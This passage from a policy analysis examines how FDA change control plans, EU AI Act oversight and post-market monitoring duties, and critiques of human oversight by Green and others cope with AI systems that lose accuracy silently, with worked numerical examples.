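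In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a set margin of the original. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer would need a new application to market that ability, because the plan included no way to test it.

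The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous one and the original. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90%, the largest allowed drop is 3 percentage points, and each update loses 1 point. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could pass and leave sensitivity at 85%. The fourth update would fail a comparison with the original because sensitivity would be 86%, 4 points lower.

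If an update fails a test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the update. The FDA also wants manufacturers to test the whole device after a change. An update to one part can cause a fault in another, as it did in Waymo's cars.

Such plans offer less protection when a device fails without an update. The FDA gives drift in the data as an example of a trigger for retraining, but somebody first has to detect the drift. In an appendix, it suggests that manufacturers consider whether they have a plan to monitor performance in use and, if not, why not, how they would notice a decline in one group of patients, and when they would go back to an earlier version. Their answers could amount to a strong monitoring programme or a weak one. The recommendations also cover only devices that the manufacturer intends to modify, although conditions can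 change where an unmodified device is used.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that many evaluations rely mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot be expected to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asked which measures people use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how clinicians' behaviour affects a device over time.

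The FDA's request creates no duties, and the agency said it was not proposing any. The request also uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms. Any later guidance would need to distinguish covariate shift from concept shift, because they require different kinds of monitoring.

### The European Union's duties and their dates

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act places duties on "providers", the companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include many systems used in hiring, education and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

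Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, they must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

If instructions do not prevent automation bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, making overseers aware of it is a weak remedy. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches. A provider could warn the nurse in the referral example about automation bias and give her a button to override the classifier, and she might still miss most of its errors. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training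 and authority, but even a competent overseer can stop checking.

Article 72 covers monitoring after a system goes on sale. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The aim is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The article does not specify how many cases the provider must check, how often, or whether it must obtain the correct answers for those cases. Much of the data has to come from the organisations that use the system.

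Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed both. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |

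The European Commission had proposed tying the start of the requirements to readiness, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards, which NIST's participants also found lacking.

Systems in the listed uses that were on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A model can become less accurate because it stays the same while the world changes, so this exemption makes less sense for models than for products that stay as safe as they were when sold. A private employer could therefore keep using an ageing hiring model that nobody has to monitor under Article 72. The exemption also gives the provider a reason to avoid major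 repairs, which could bring the system under the Act.

### Whether people can provide the oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like Article 14 require oversight that people cannot provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without a person, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from earlier research that people are poor at judging an algorithm's output and at deciding when to override it.

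His second objection is that such policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. They make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is in charge, and they let the agency and the vendor shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification before the agency was allowed to adopt the algorithm.

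Imperfect oversight can fix errors that would otherwise remain, as when programmers in the coding experiment fixed 39% of silent defects. But reviewers can also overturn correct answers. Suppose a system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40% of these errors but also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct answers. She removes 200 errors and adds 285, so the total rises to 585. She improves the result only if she overturns fewer than about 2.1% of the correct answers. An organisation therefore has to measure both rates to know whether oversight helps, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

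Another reply is that people can do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person may also be there to take responsibility, explain a decision or treat the people it affects with dignity. They want lawmakers to specify which role the person is meant to fill. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to explain a decision even if the doctor would not have improved it. This argument supports oversight rules, but it gives no reason to expect the doctor to notice a silent failure.

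Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes institutions that account for this. For example, overseers could decide collectively and serve limited terms. Collective decisions would be a better safeguard if each member judged the case before seeing the system's answer, though this would take more time.

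Article 14 is only one of the Act's requirements. Providers must also manage risks, meet accuracy standards and monitor performance, so an overseer is not supposed to make up for a bad system alone. Green's objection is therefore strongest when an organisation offers a person's presence as its main evidence of safety. His remedy, a review before adoption, also has a gap, because it would examine how the system and its overseers perform under the conditions at that time. An agency would have to repeat the review after a distribution shift, and would first need to know that the shift had occurred.

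### Catching a failure or recording it

Some of these duties could reveal a failure that nobody has noticed, while others begin only after someone has noticed it.

| Duty | When it applies | Could it catch a silent failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an update under an FDA change control plan | Before a planned change | Yes, if the update causes the failure and the tests include such cases |
| Retraining a device when data drift | After a monitor detects a change | Only if the change is one the monitor can detect |
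| Human oversight under Article 14 | While the system is in use | Only if the overseer examines evidence besides the system's answer |
| Monitoring under Article 72 | Throughout the system's life | Yes, if the plan includes fresh correct answers |
| Keeping automatic logs | While the system is in use | Not by itself, but logs help investigators reconstruct a failure |
| Reporting serious incidents | After someone links serious harm to the system | No |

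Recording incidents is still useful. A report about one hospital's failure can lead others to check their own systems, and a regulator can use incident records to test whether a repair worked, as NHTSA is doing with Waymo's school-bus recall. But when a system loses accuracy gradually, incident reports can take a very long time to reveal the problem.

Suppose the health service's classifier handles 10,000 letters a month, and the move to rural practices raises its monthly errors from 500 to 1,300. If one error in 1,000 leads to an incident report, the service would expect about three reports in the six months before the move and eight in the six months after. If the error rate had not changed, there would be only about a 1% chance of eight or more reports. Someone might therefore suspect a problem after six months, but by then the classifier would have made 4,800 extra errors.

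If the monitoring plan instead had a clinician label 400 randomly chosen letters a month, the work would take her about 20 hours, and she would expect to find 52 errors in the first month after the change, up from the usual 20. Article 72 would allow a provider to choose such a plan, but its wording does not require one.
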